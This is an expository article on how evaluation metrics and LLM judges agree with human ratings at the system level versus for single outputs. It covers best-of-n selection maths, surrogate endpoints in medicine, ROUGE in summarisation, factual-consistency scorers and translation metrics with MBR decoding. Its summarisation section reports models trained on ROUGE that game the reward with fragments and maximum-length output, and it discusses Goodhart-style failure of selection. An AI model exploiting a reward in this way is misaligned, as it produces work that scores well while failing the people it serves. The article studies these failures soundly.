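System-level agreement is an ecological correlation in which the systems are the regions and their outputs are the residents. Robinson's explanation applies here too. Regional percentages are the totals of a table, and many different tables have the same totals. Suppose half of a system's 100 outputs are good and a scorer passes 50 of the 100. The pass rate matches the true share of good outputs whether the scorer passed the 50 good outputs or the 50 bad ones. Correlating these rates across a dozen systems doesn't show which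 outputs the scorer passed.

Robinson also found that merging small regions into large ones tended to raise the correlation. The correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the nine divisions. Similarly, a scorer's system-level correlation tends to rise as the test set grows, even though the scorer gets no better at scoring a single output.

According to *Individuals are not small groups, II* (2019), the psychologist E. L. Thorndike warned against the inference in 1939, and the sociologist Hanan Selvin first used the name "ecological fallacy" in a 1958 paper.

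### What best-of-n selection gains

The within-input correlation also determines, under some assumptions, how much a team gains from best-of-n selection. Take a single input with n candidates. The candidates' quality varies around an average μ with standard deviation σ, and their scores correlate with their quality at ρ. If scores and quality are jointly normal, a candidate whose score is t standard deviations above average has an expected quality of

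μ + ρσt

Let kₙ be the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the n scores lies, on average, kₙ standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain over picking at random is therefore

gain = ρ × σ × kₙ

A perfect scorer has ρ = 1 and gains σ × kₙ. Recovery is the judge's gain divided by the perfect scorer's gain, so it equals ρ. In this model, a judge with a within-input correlation of 0.3 gets 30% of the available improvement, however many candidates there are.

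With a spread in quality of σ = 10 points, the gains are as follows.

| Candidates n | kₙ | Gain with perfect selection | Gain with ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 17.7 | 5.3 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 23.4 | 7.0 |

The returns from extra candidates diminish quickly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which analyses best-of-n in a similar model, notes that kₙ never exceeds √(2 ln n) and approaches it as n grows. Improving the scorer often takes fewer resources than adding candidates. With ρ = 0.6, four candidates give about the same gain as 32 candidates with ρ = 0.3. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, σ is close to zero, so the formula gives almost no gain even for a perfect scorer.

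The formula applies to one input at a time. Over many inputs, recovery is a weighted average of the correlations, in which each input counts in proportion to the spread of its candidates:

recovery = Σⱼ ρⱼσⱼ / Σⱼ σⱼ

In the earlier three-by-three example, the correlations were 1, −1 and −1, and the spreads of the human scores were 2.45, 0.82 and 0.82. The formula gives 0.82/4.08 = 0.2, which is the share of the possible gain that the metric's picks achieved. The plain average of the correlations (−0.33) and the PDP (0.71) differ from that share because they weight the inputs differently.

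### When the formula fails

Landesberg derives the same result and treats it as a baseline. The recovery predicted from GPT-5's within-prompt correlation was 27%, and the measured recovery was 21%. Landesberg attributes the gap to ties, extreme values that don't follow a normal distribution, and noise that may vary with quality.

**Ties.** The normal model doesn't account for picks that ties leave to chance, because two continuous scores are never exactly equal. Landesberg simulated a judge with a fixed amount of noise and rounded its scores more and more coarsely. Recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 possible scores and 40.8% with five. Rounding alone therefore lowers recovery only slightly until the scale gets very coarse. Recalibrating the scores afterwards with a strictly increasing transformation can correct a scorer's averages but not its picks, because the highest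 score stays highest and ties stay tied.

**Heavy tails.** As the number of candidates grows, selection depends on a smaller and smaller part of the score distribution. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of possible scores nearly half the time. A correlation computed over all outputs contains little information about that top 1%. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this top range for the case where quality has an upper limit and the score is quality plus an independent error.

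With normal errors, the quality of the pick keeps rising towards the maximum, because large errors become improbable so fast that an extreme score is strong evidence of high quality. With errors from a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink by a constant factor per point, higher scores add no further evidence above a certain level, and the quality of the pick levels off below the maximum. With heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, an extreme score is eventually almost all error, so the quality of the pick rises at first, peaks and then falls back to that of a random choice. A higher correlation delays and reduces that decline but doesn't prevent it.

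This refines the contrast that *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* drew between normal and power-law discrepancies. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) includes a simple simulation of both extremes, with n up to 65,536. When the error was normal, the true value of the selected sample rose steadily with n. When the error followed a Lévy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails, the true value never rose significantly above that of a random sample.

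Selection can fail even when a scorer's errors are normally distributed, if their size depends on quality. Suppose a scorer is fairly precise about good answers and erratic about bad ones. The highest scores in a large pool will then tend to go to bad answers with lucky errors, and picking the top scorer can be worse than picking at random. Gui and colleagues reproduced this in simulations. In one case, the quality of the selected answer fell as the pool size n grew, although the scorer had a rank accuracy of 0.83, which would look reassuring in a validation table.

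Gui and colleagues also checked learned reward models on real pools of 32 responses per prompt, covering five tasks and four generating models. Failures at the top of the score range were rare, and all occurred in code generation. But a pool of 32 can't reveal a decline that begins at 200 candidates, so the result is reassuring only for modest values of n.

A metric's or judge's preference for length, confident wording or a particular format doesn't cancel if one model's candidate answers vary in those features. If the feature is unrelated to quality, the bias lowers ρ, the correlation between score and quality, just as noise would. If the feature is more common in worse answers, ρ can become negative, and choosing the highest score is then worse than choosing at random. Reinforcement learning may average out some of the noise, but not a consistent preference.

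### Two levels of validity in medicine

Medical statisticians faced a closely related problem when they wanted to shorten clinical trials by using surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome doctors care about, usually because they are available sooner. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, proposed testing a surrogate at two levels. Individual-level validity is how closely the surrogate tracks the true outcome across patients, after adjusting for trial and treatment effects. Trial-level validity is how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true outcome across trials. Each has its own R², the share of variance that one quantity explains in the other.

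Buyse and colleagues' main example used four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients. The true outcome was survival, and the surrogate was the time until the disease progressed. To get enough data points to estimate R² at the trial level, they split the two larger trials by treatment centre, which gave 50 units. R² was about 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the individual level, and they accepted the surrogate. In a trial for macular degeneration, an eye disease, they tested whether vision after six months could stand in for vision after a year. R² was 0.69 at the trial level and 0.48 at the individual level, and they rejected the surrogate.

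Comparing treatments through a surrogate is like comparing systems through a scorer, so trial-level validity corresponds to system-level agreement. The parallel is looser for single outputs because each patient in these trials received only one treatment. The individual-level figure therefore compares different patients on the same treatment, much as per-system agreement compares one system's outputs on different inputs. The trials have no counterpart to several candidate outputs for one input. A scorer that passed the equivalents of both medical tests would still need a separate test of within-input agreement before anyone used it for best-of-n selection.

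In medicine, the familiar mistake is the reverse one of assuming that a measurement that predicts how patients fare also shows which drug helps them. Buyse and colleagues cite encainide and flecainide, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved for their effect on irregular heart rhythms and which proved harmful. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for people planning trials, therefore says that validation should show an association at both the patient level and the trial level. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* explains that bodies that decide which treatments to fund give more weight to the trial-level association. That makes sense, because their decisions are about treatments. By the same reasoning, a team that selects single outputs should give most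 weight to evidence about single outputs.

### Accurate on single outputs, wrong about systems

The medical mistake has an equivalent in automatic evaluation. Return to systems A and B, where A is better on 60% of inputs, and take a much better judge that is right 80% of the time. Suppose it is right on 70% of the inputs where A is better and on 95% of those where B is better. It then prefers A on only

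0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.44

of inputs, and with enough data it will rank B first. The judge that was right only 60% of the time ranked the systems correctly because its errors fell equally on both.

von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, put the general condition this way. For each system k, let fₖ(x) be the average human rating of its outputs that score x. Ranking systems by their average scores takes for granted that fₖ is the same function for every system. If system 1's outputs are really C points better than system 2's at every score, two systems with equal average scores can differ by C in quality, and no correlation over pooled outputs will expose it.

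The test case was XCOMET, a trained translation metric with a high segment-level correlation of 0.65 on Chinese-to-English data from WMT 2023. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for the best of the 15 systems and −10.2 for the worst, on a scale where zero means no errors. The metric ranked the worst system 12th.

Noise alone can explain part of the gap between −5.2 and −10.2. When a noisy scorer gives the same middling mark to an output from a strong system and one from a weak system, the strong system's output is more likely to be a good one that was scored too low by chance. The two averages would therefore differ even if the scorer's errors had the same distribution for both systems. But this kind of noise doesn't explain a wrong ranking over nearly 2,000 sentences per system. XCOMET placed the worst system above one that human raters had put three places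 higher, by a clear margin, and that looks like bias.

The evidence from fact-checking is weaker. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compared systems by how often automatic evaluators found their outputs unsupported by the sources. Averaged over eight datasets, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of system pairs wrong, and Bespoke-7B, a smaller specialised model, got 20% wrong. These percentages are rough because each dataset had only a handful of systems, and most were too close to tell apart using the human labels.

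A judge that only passes or fails outputs can be very inaccurate and still rank every system correctly, provided its error rates are the same for all of them. Suppose it passes a share t of good outputs and a share f of bad ones. A system whose true share of good outputs is p then gets a pass rate of f + (t − f)p, which rises with p whenever t is greater than f.

That protection disappears when the scale has three or more marks. Suppose a judge marks every true 1 and every true 3 correctly but gives a true 2 a mark of 1 in 60% of cases. A system whose outputs are all 2s has a true average of 2.0, but the judge's marks average 1.4. A system with 55% 1s and 45% 3s has a true average of 1.9, and the judge's marks also average 1.9. The judge therefore ranks the worse system first, although it applies the same rule to both.

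The difficulty goes beyond simple averages. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove that when judges choose among three or more possible marks, there are systems whose true order no method can recover from the marks alone, even with unlimited data, any number of judges and error rates that are the same for all systems. This doesn't mean that such rankings are usually wrong. When the researchers varied their assumptions about the judges' reliability, the rankings held up on some benchmarks, including one of news summaries, but not on the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. Confidence intervals that reflect only the number of test questions leave out this uncertainty about the judges.

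## Summarisation: from ROUGE as a ranking measure to ROUGE as a reward

Summarisation researchers first used ROUGE to rank systems and later trained systems to score well on it. At both stages they asked people to rate the summaries, so their papers show how well the metric served each purpose.

### How ROUGE scores a summary

ROUGE, which compares a summary with a human-written reference, has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Most papers combine two shares into one score:

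precision P = matches / total in the summary

recall R = matches / total in the reference

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "The police arrested the driver on Monday", and two systems produce these summaries:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver arrested the police on Monday | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Officers detained a motorist on Monday | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

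The first summary reverses who arrested whom, but it uses the same seven words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is perfect. The second is correct but shares only "on Monday" with the reference. Such errors may cancel out over hundreds of articles, but a program that used ROUGE to choose between these two summaries would choose the false one.

### The evidence for ranking

According to Oliva and colleagues, ROUGE was first validated at the system level, using data from 2001 to 2003 from the Document Understanding Conference, a contest for summarisation systems. Agreement at that level suited the contests, whose organisers wanted to know which system was best.

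Later researchers collected human ratings of newer systems' summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts rate 16 systems' summaries of 100 articles for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) built the REALSumm dataset from 25 systems' summaries of 100 articles. They split each reference summary into about ten short facts, and crowd workers marked which facts a reader could infer from each system's summary.

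The 2021 resampling study by Deutsch and colleagues used both datasets and an older one from a 2008 contest with 58 systems and 48 document sets. On the 2008 data, the 95% interval for ROUGE-2's system-level tau was 0.49 to 0.74. Without ties, that means ROUGE-2 orders 13% to 26% of system pairs wrongly. The interval is much narrower than on SummEval, which has far fewer systems.

ROUGE-1's correlation on SummEval was about 0.6 at the system level and 0.3 within inputs. The confidence intervals were generally narrower within inputs than at the system level, so the 0.3 estimate is more certain.

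### A metric that ranks systems better than people do

The gap between the two levels is larger for some metrics than for ROUGE. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) introduced QAEval, which generates questions from the reference and checks how many a model can answer correctly from the summary. The EM version requires an exact match with the expected answer, and the F1 version gives credit for partial overlap. APES, an older metric, uses only questions about named entities such as people and places. In the Pyramid method, human annotators check which facts from the references appear in the summary. The table gives Pearson correlations with expert ratings.

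| Scorer | 2008 contest, systems | 2008 contest, within inputs | SummEval, systems | SummEval, within inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| APES | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| QAEval-EM | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| QAEval-F1 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Pyramid (manual) | 0.90 | 0.59 | – | – |

On the contest data, QAEval-EM ranked systems slightly better than the human annotators' Pyramid scores did, but it was much worse than ROUGE at ordering summaries of the same documents. A team that used the system-level results to choose a metric for selecting individual summaries would have picked one of the weaker options.

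The paper attributes this to noise. QAEval often fails to recognise a correct answer when it is worded differently from the expected one. In one case, the expected answer was "The February assassination", and the model answered with the killing of Lebanon's former prime minister, which was correct but scored almost nothing. Such failures largely average out for systems, because a system's score is based on more than 5,000 questions and a single summary's on only about 110.

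Two experiments support this account. When people did both the answering and the checking, the within-input correlation on the contest data rose from 0.31 to 0.58. However, that test used only four systems and ten document sets, and the same change made almost no difference on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. The second experiment provides stronger evidence. Using four references instead of one, which provides more questions, raised QAEval-F1's within-input correlation by 0.15, or 49%, while its system-level correlation rose only from 0.85 to 0.90.

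### Better on single summaries than on systems

A metric can also be better at comparing summaries of the same article than at comparing systems. Bhandari and colleagues tested MoverScore, which compares the meanings of words in the summary and the reference, on 11 extractive systems, which build summaries from the article's sentences instead of writing new text. MoverScore's correlation with human scores was 0.05 across systems and 0.74 among summaries of the same article. Most of the other metrics were also better at comparing extractive summaries than extractive systems.

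The range of quality probably explains part of this. Bhandari and colleagues chose top-scoring systems, whose averages may be close together even when they pick very different sentences from the same article. A correlation over 11 systems is also imprecise. Still, the result is good evidence that a metric that is weak at ranking systems can help choose between individual outputs.

It is also the best evidence for ROUGE as a selection score, since the ROUGE variants were strong indicators of good extractive summaries in this test. But the human score measured only how much of the reference's content a summary covered, which is close to what ROUGE measures. The human score did not account for readability or for false statements added to the summary.

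### Systems half a point apart

Researchers usually compare a new system with a recent one that is nearly as good. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported improvement on the CNN and Daily Mail articles was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, on a scale of 0 to 100. They then recalculated ROUGE's agreement with human ratings using only pairs of systems at most 0.5 points apart.

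| Dataset | Tau, all pairs | Tau, pairs within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 |

Most of ROUGE's agreement with people therefore came from pairs that were far apart and easy to order. The tau for BERTScore, which matches words by the similarity of their meanings in context, fell less steeply, from 0.77 for all pairs on SummEval to 0.42 for the closest fifth.

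Random error in ROUGE explains little of the drop, because Deutsch and colleagues averaged ROUGE over all 11,490 test articles, and at that size its rankings hardly change from one sample to another. The rest comes from bias in ROUGE or noise in the human ratings, which covered only 100 articles, but the experiment can't separate the two. It also used few system pairs, about 24 on SummEval, and Deutsch and colleagues present the figures as best estimates. They add that ROUGE correctly orders systems 5 to 10 points apart, so steady gains over several years probably reflect real progress.

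### Training on ROUGE

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher used ROUGE as a training reward. Ordinary supervised training teaches a model to predict each next word of the reference, so it penalises a good summary that orders its material differently. Rewarding the finished summary instead gives the model more freedom in how it orders the material.

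For each article, their model wrote two summaries. It produced one by sampling words at random according to its own probabilities, and the other by taking the most probable word every time. The training loss was

L = ( r(most probable) − r(sampled) ) × log p(sampled)

where r is the ROUGE-L score and p is the probability that the model gives to the sampled summary. If the sampled summary scores higher than the other one, minimising L makes it more probable, and if it scores lower, less probable. Every update therefore depends on the difference between two ROUGE scores for the same article, which system-level validation doesn't test.

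Paulus and colleagues compared supervised training, training on ROUGE alone, and training on a mixture of the two losses. For 100 test articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
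| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE reward produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the worst summaries. Even relevance fell, though ROUGE is supposed to reflect a summary's content. In one example about a Formula 1 race, the ROUGE-trained model's summary began well and then broke down into fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps", yet it scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the supervised model's summary. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, almost every summary ran to the maximum length, and many stopped mid-sentence.

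A validation on existing systems would not have predicted this. Across SummEval's 16 systems, ROUGE-1 had a tau of 0.52 with the experts' fluency ratings, higher than the 0.41 it had with relevance. The figures for ROUGE-L were 0.26 and 0.24. Systems that choose content well also tend to write good sentences, so a metric that counts shared words can track fluency across systems. Training on the metric removes that connection, because the model can raise its score with fragments that no ordinary system would write.

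### Rewards that did improve summaries

First, in ROUGE's defence, the model trained on the mixture of losses beat the supervised model by 0.28 points for readability and 0.31 for relevance on a ten-point scale, and also scored higher on ROUGE. These gains are modest, but they show that a flawed reward can help if another part of the training keeps the text fluent.

Two studies from 2018 also reported success. In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, Chen and Bansal used a ROUGE-L reward to train the part of their system that picks sentences, while another part rewrote them. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal combined ROUGE with rewards for covering key phrases and for entailment, meaning that one text follows logically from another. In both studies, crowd workers compared 100 summaries with those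 of the pointer-generator, a well-known supervised model, and judged the new system's summaries more relevant and readable.

Fabbri and colleagues later had experts rate outputs of both systems on a scale of 1 to 5. They also included RNES, an extractive system with a reward for ROUGE and coherence, and Lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article.

| System | ROUGE-1 | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
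|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 39.2 | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 | 3.55 |
| Chen and Bansal | 40.6 | 2.38 | 4.67 | 4.50 | 3.52 |
| Pasunuru and Bansal | 40.2 | 3.44 | 4.82 | 4.86 | 3.83 |
| RNES | 40.9 | 3.71 | 4.97 | 4.81 | 4.06 |
| Lead-3 | 39.9 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |

The experts confirmed the advantage of Pasunuru and Bansal's combined reward on all four qualities. But they disagreed with the crowd workers about Chen and Bansal's system, rating it almost a point less coherent than the pointer-generator. The type of rater may explain this disagreement, since the correlation between crowd workers' and experts' ratings of the same SummEval summaries was close to zero.

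All three systems trained with ROUGE in their reward score higher than Lead-3 on ROUGE-1, but the experts rated all three lower than Lead-3 on every quality. Copying the opening, as Lead-3 does, works unusually well for news because journalists put the main facts first. A researcher who had only the ROUGE scores would have concluded that all three systems were better than Lead-3.

The references are part of the problem. The experts gave them 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, below both Lead-3 and BART, a pretrained model that scored 4.18 and 4.25. Many of the references are bullet points run together, and some contain links or teasers for other articles. Even a summary that is better than its reference can't score higher on ROUGE than the reference itself.

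### A reward learned from human choices

Stiennon and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a model of human preferences in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They took posts from the website Reddit, generated several summaries of each, and asked people which of two summaries of the same post was better. They then trained a reward model r to give the preferred summary the higher score, using the loss

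L = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

where σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability. Both summaries belong to the same post, so the training data match the comparison that selection and reinforcement learning require.

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with learned reward models using best-of-n selection. A supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post, and either ROUGE or one of three reward models selected one. People judged ROUGE's selections to be significantly worse than the reward models', and ROUGE's selections deteriorated much sooner as the number of candidates grew. This experiment directly tested ROUGE at choosing single summaries, and it gave ROUGE the advantage of an existing reference summary, which wouldn't be available in practice. The reward models needed only the post.

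The reward models' picks also got worse under enough selection, but more slowly than ROUGE's. The comparison favours the reward models because they had learned from human choices between summaries of this kind, while ROUGE is a general formula. It therefore shows that training directly on the relevant kind of human choice helps, but not that any learned reward would beat ROUGE on unfamiliar text.

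Stiennon and colleagues then used the learned reward in reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the supervised model. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), human judges preferred the resulting summaries to the references 61% of the time. This is the clearest success among these rewards, because the model surpassed the references, which would get a perfect ROUGE score.

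They also found that best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality at equal average reward. A team can therefore partly test a proposed reward before paying for a training run, by using the reward to select summaries and asking people to judge them.

### Scorers for factual consistency

ROUGE can give a perfect score to a summary that reverses the facts, so researchers have built scorers that check whether the source document supports a summary. FactCC classifies each summary sentence as supported by the source or not, and DAE does the same for each grammatical link between words.

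*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) tested such scorers on 1,600 extractive summaries by 16 systems. Two annotators checked each summary for five kinds of problem, including pronouns that seem to refer to the wrong person and selections that leave a false impression. They found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries, even though every word came from the article. The table shows how well each scorer's results correlated with how many of the five kinds of problem each summary had.

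| Scorer | Systems | Within inputs | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| DAE | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| ExtEval | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

FactCC looks useful for finding the most misleading system, but it is almost useless for finding an individual misleading summary. The test is hard for FactCC and DAE because their designers built them to catch false statements in reworded text. ExtEval did better, partly because Zhang and colleagues designed it for these five problems, but its correlation still fell by almost half from systems to single summaries.

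Two of the 16 systems were "oracles", programs that use the reference to extract whichever sentences or parts of sentences maximise ROUGE. They show what near-perfect selection by ROUGE produces. They had the most problems of the 16 systems, and Lead-3 had the fewest. One oracle joined two fragments of an article about Mount Everest, so that more than 200 climbers seemed to have died "to clean up the trash", when they had died trying to reach the summit.

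### What a consistency reward would encourage

A model trained on a consistency score can easily raise it by copying from the article. On SummEval, the average length of the passages that a system copied had a tau of 0.65 with the experts' consistency ratings, compared with 0.53 for ROUGE-1. The share of three-word sequences that did not occur in the article had a tau of −0.57. Systems that wrote longer summaries also tended to get better consistency ratings. These correlations come from existing systems, not from training on the score, but they suggest that a consistency reward would favour long copied passages. As the extractive summaries show, copying doesn't guarantee a faithful summary.

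Rewarding consistency can also produce vague summaries, because a consistency scorer checks only what a summary asserts. "The police made an arrest" can score as well as a summary that names the suspect and the charge. Training therefore also needs a reward for coverage. In Pasunuru and Bansal's experiments, combining entailment and ROUGE rewards gave higher scores on every ROUGE variant than the entailment reward alone, but this is weak evidence, since a ROUGE reward should raise ROUGE. More convincingly, the experts rated the paper's full combination above the pointer-generator on both consistency (4.82 vs. 4.65) and relevance (3.83 vs. 3.55), so the gain in consistency didn't come from covering less of the important content.

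LLM judges can consider consistency and coverage together. In a 2025 review, Oliva and colleagues cite a comparison in which LLM judges agreed with people better than older metrics did, though the correlations were still low to moderate and varied widely between methods. Asking a judge to explain its rating improved agreement significantly. Oliva and colleagues also warn that LLM judges may give high scores to polished but inaccurate text. A summariser trained on such a judge could learn to write more smoothly without becoming more accurate, roughly the reverse of what happened when Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE.

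## Translation: choosing among candidate translations with a quality metric

Translation researchers test their metrics against new human ratings every year, and WMT (2026) links to ratings from its contests going back to 2008. Researchers also routinely use the same metrics to pick one translation from several candidates. They can therefore compare how well a metric ranks systems with how good its individual picks are.

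### One wrong digit

Suppose the reference translation is "The last train to Leeds leaves tonight at 9:15". One candidate is identical except that it gives the time as 9:50. Another is worded slightly differently but gives the right time.

| Candidate | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| The last train to Leeds leaves tonight at 9:50 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| The final train to Leeds departs tonight at 9:15 | 0 | 0.63 |

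Let pₙ be the share of the candidate's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BLEU is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 unless the candidate is shorter than the reference, in which case it is e^(1 − r/c) for a reference of r words and a candidate of c words. The second candidate shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so p₄ is zero, and so is the whole score. This rarely happens over a test set, because BLEU adds up the matches from all the sentences before multiplying the precisions. When scoring a single sentence, people usually add a small constant to the counts to avoid zeros.

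chrF compares sequences of one to six characters instead of whole words, so it gives some credit for "depart" when the reference has "departs". It averages precision P and recall R over the six lengths and combines them as 5PR / (4P + R), which gives recall more weight. Both metrics still score the wrong departure time far above the correct paraphrase.

COMET should handle the paraphrase much better. It converts the source, the candidate and the reference into one vector each, and a small network trained on human ratings turns comparisons of these vectors into a score. According to Lavie and colleagues, COMET-22, the version that WMT uses as a baseline, was trained on ratings collected between 2017 and 2019. The vectors represent "departs" and "leaves" as close in meaning, but they may also represent 9:15 and 9:50 as close.

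### The record of the contests

In 2018, Wei noted that BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 for systems but below 0.5 for segments. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) replaced WMT's 2020 ratings with ratings by professional translators who marked each error. This completely changed the ranking of the metrics, and almost all of them agreed with the professionals better than WMT's original human ratings did. Even with these better ratings, the metrics generally agreed with the professionals much less on segments than on systems. Agreement on systems was higher for English to German than for Chinese to English, but agreement on segments was higher for Chinese to English.

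The latest results come from the 2026 contest. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, reproduces them for eight translation directions.

| Scorer | Systems, 2025 | Segments, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Segments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
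| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |

spBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words. The system figures are soft pairwise accuracy, which tests whether a metric is as sure of each ranking as the human ratings justify. For each pair of systems, it takes the p-value for one being better according to the human ratings, pₕ, and the same p-value according to the metric, pₘ, and averages 1 − |pₕ − pₘ| over all pairs. A sentinel that sees only the source text got 0.509 in 2025, so about half of the scale is free.

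The segment figures for 2025 are pairwise accuracy with tie calibration, and those for 2026 are PDP, the correlation of score differences that Dilanni and Deutsch proposed. The rise from 0.489 to 0.736 is therefore not a measure of progress, though the order within each column is still informative. In 2025 the best LLM judge for ranking systems was behind chrF on segments, while in 2026 Gemini was ahead of chrF on both systems and segments. Newer models are probably better judges, and PDP also penalizes tied scores less.

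A weaker judge still did better on systems than on segments in 2026. A scorer that used Llama 3.3 70B got 0.884 for systems, about the same as spBLEU, but only 0.510 for segments. COMET-22 ranked systems less well than chrF but did slightly better on segments.

The 2026 WMT contest came closer to testing selection than earlier ones because human raters saw three translations of the same text side by side. It also used segments of several sentences, which tends to raise agreement. The references were machine translations that had been post-edited or automatically selected, which may have put metrics that depend on a reference at a disadvantage.

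People also find it hard to choose among candidate translations. The *Hy-MT3* team asked ten English majors to score three translations of each of 217 texts, and language experts revised and averaged the scores to make a gold standard. On average, an annotator agreed with the gold standard on 54.7% of pairs. The team's own LLM judge, TransRubric, agreed on 59.9%, and the best annotator on 61.3%. The annotators' agreement was low even though their own scores had gone into the gold standard. When candidates are this close, a metric's choice between them can't improve or worsen the result much.

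### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

COMET, BLEU and chrF all need a reference, and a system that is translating a new text doesn't have one. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, gets round this by using the candidates as references for each other:

1. Sample n candidate translations from the model.
2. Score each candidate with the metric, treating each of the others in turn as the reference.
3. Average each candidate's scores and keep the candidate with the highest average.

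In symbols, with u(y, y′) for the metric's score of y against y′, the method keeps the candidate y that maximises

(1/(n − 1)) Σ u(y, y′), summed over the other candidates y′

The model's samples roughly represent the translations of the source that are good by its own estimate. Since the right one is unknown, the safest choice is the one with the lowest average loss when each of the others is treated as the true reference. This expected loss is called the "Bayes risk". Choosing among n candidates takes n(n − 1) comparisons, or 380 for 20 candidates.

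Here is the calculation for three nine-word candidate translations of a source that gives the time as 9:15. The metric is the share of words that two candidates have in common.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The last train to Leeds leaves tonight at 9:50 | – | 6/9 | 6/9 | 0.67 |
| B: The final train to Leeds departs tonight at 9:15 | 6/9 | – | 5/9 | 0.61 |
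| C: The last service for Leeds leaves tonight at 9:15 | 6/9 | 5/9 | – | 0.61 |

MBR picks A, the only one of the three candidates with the wrong time, because A has the most typical wording and the metric counts a wrong time as just one more different word. A metric that recognised synonyms and penalised the wrong time heavily would choose B or C. But if most of the candidates had the wrong time, even a very good metric would probably choose one of those, because most of the references would be wrong too.

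In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used MBR to look for this kind of weakness. They used COMET to choose among sampled translations between English and German, in both directions, and examined the results. COMET was not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names. Training it further on synthetic examples of such errors did not fully remove the problem.

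Ordinary validation can miss this weakness. Few translations in a test set contain a wrong number, and most systems copy numbers correctly, so the weakness hardly affects a ranking of systems. Sampling candidates produces more of these errors, and the metric is then used to choose between candidates that differ in little else.

### People often prefer the selected translations

Still, metric-based selection works. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag and colleagues (2022) used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a translation with a reference. Human evaluators rated the results significantly better than the output of beam search, the usual method to search for the translation to which the model assigns the highest probability. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes and colleagues (2022) also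 found that people preferred translations selected with trained metrics.

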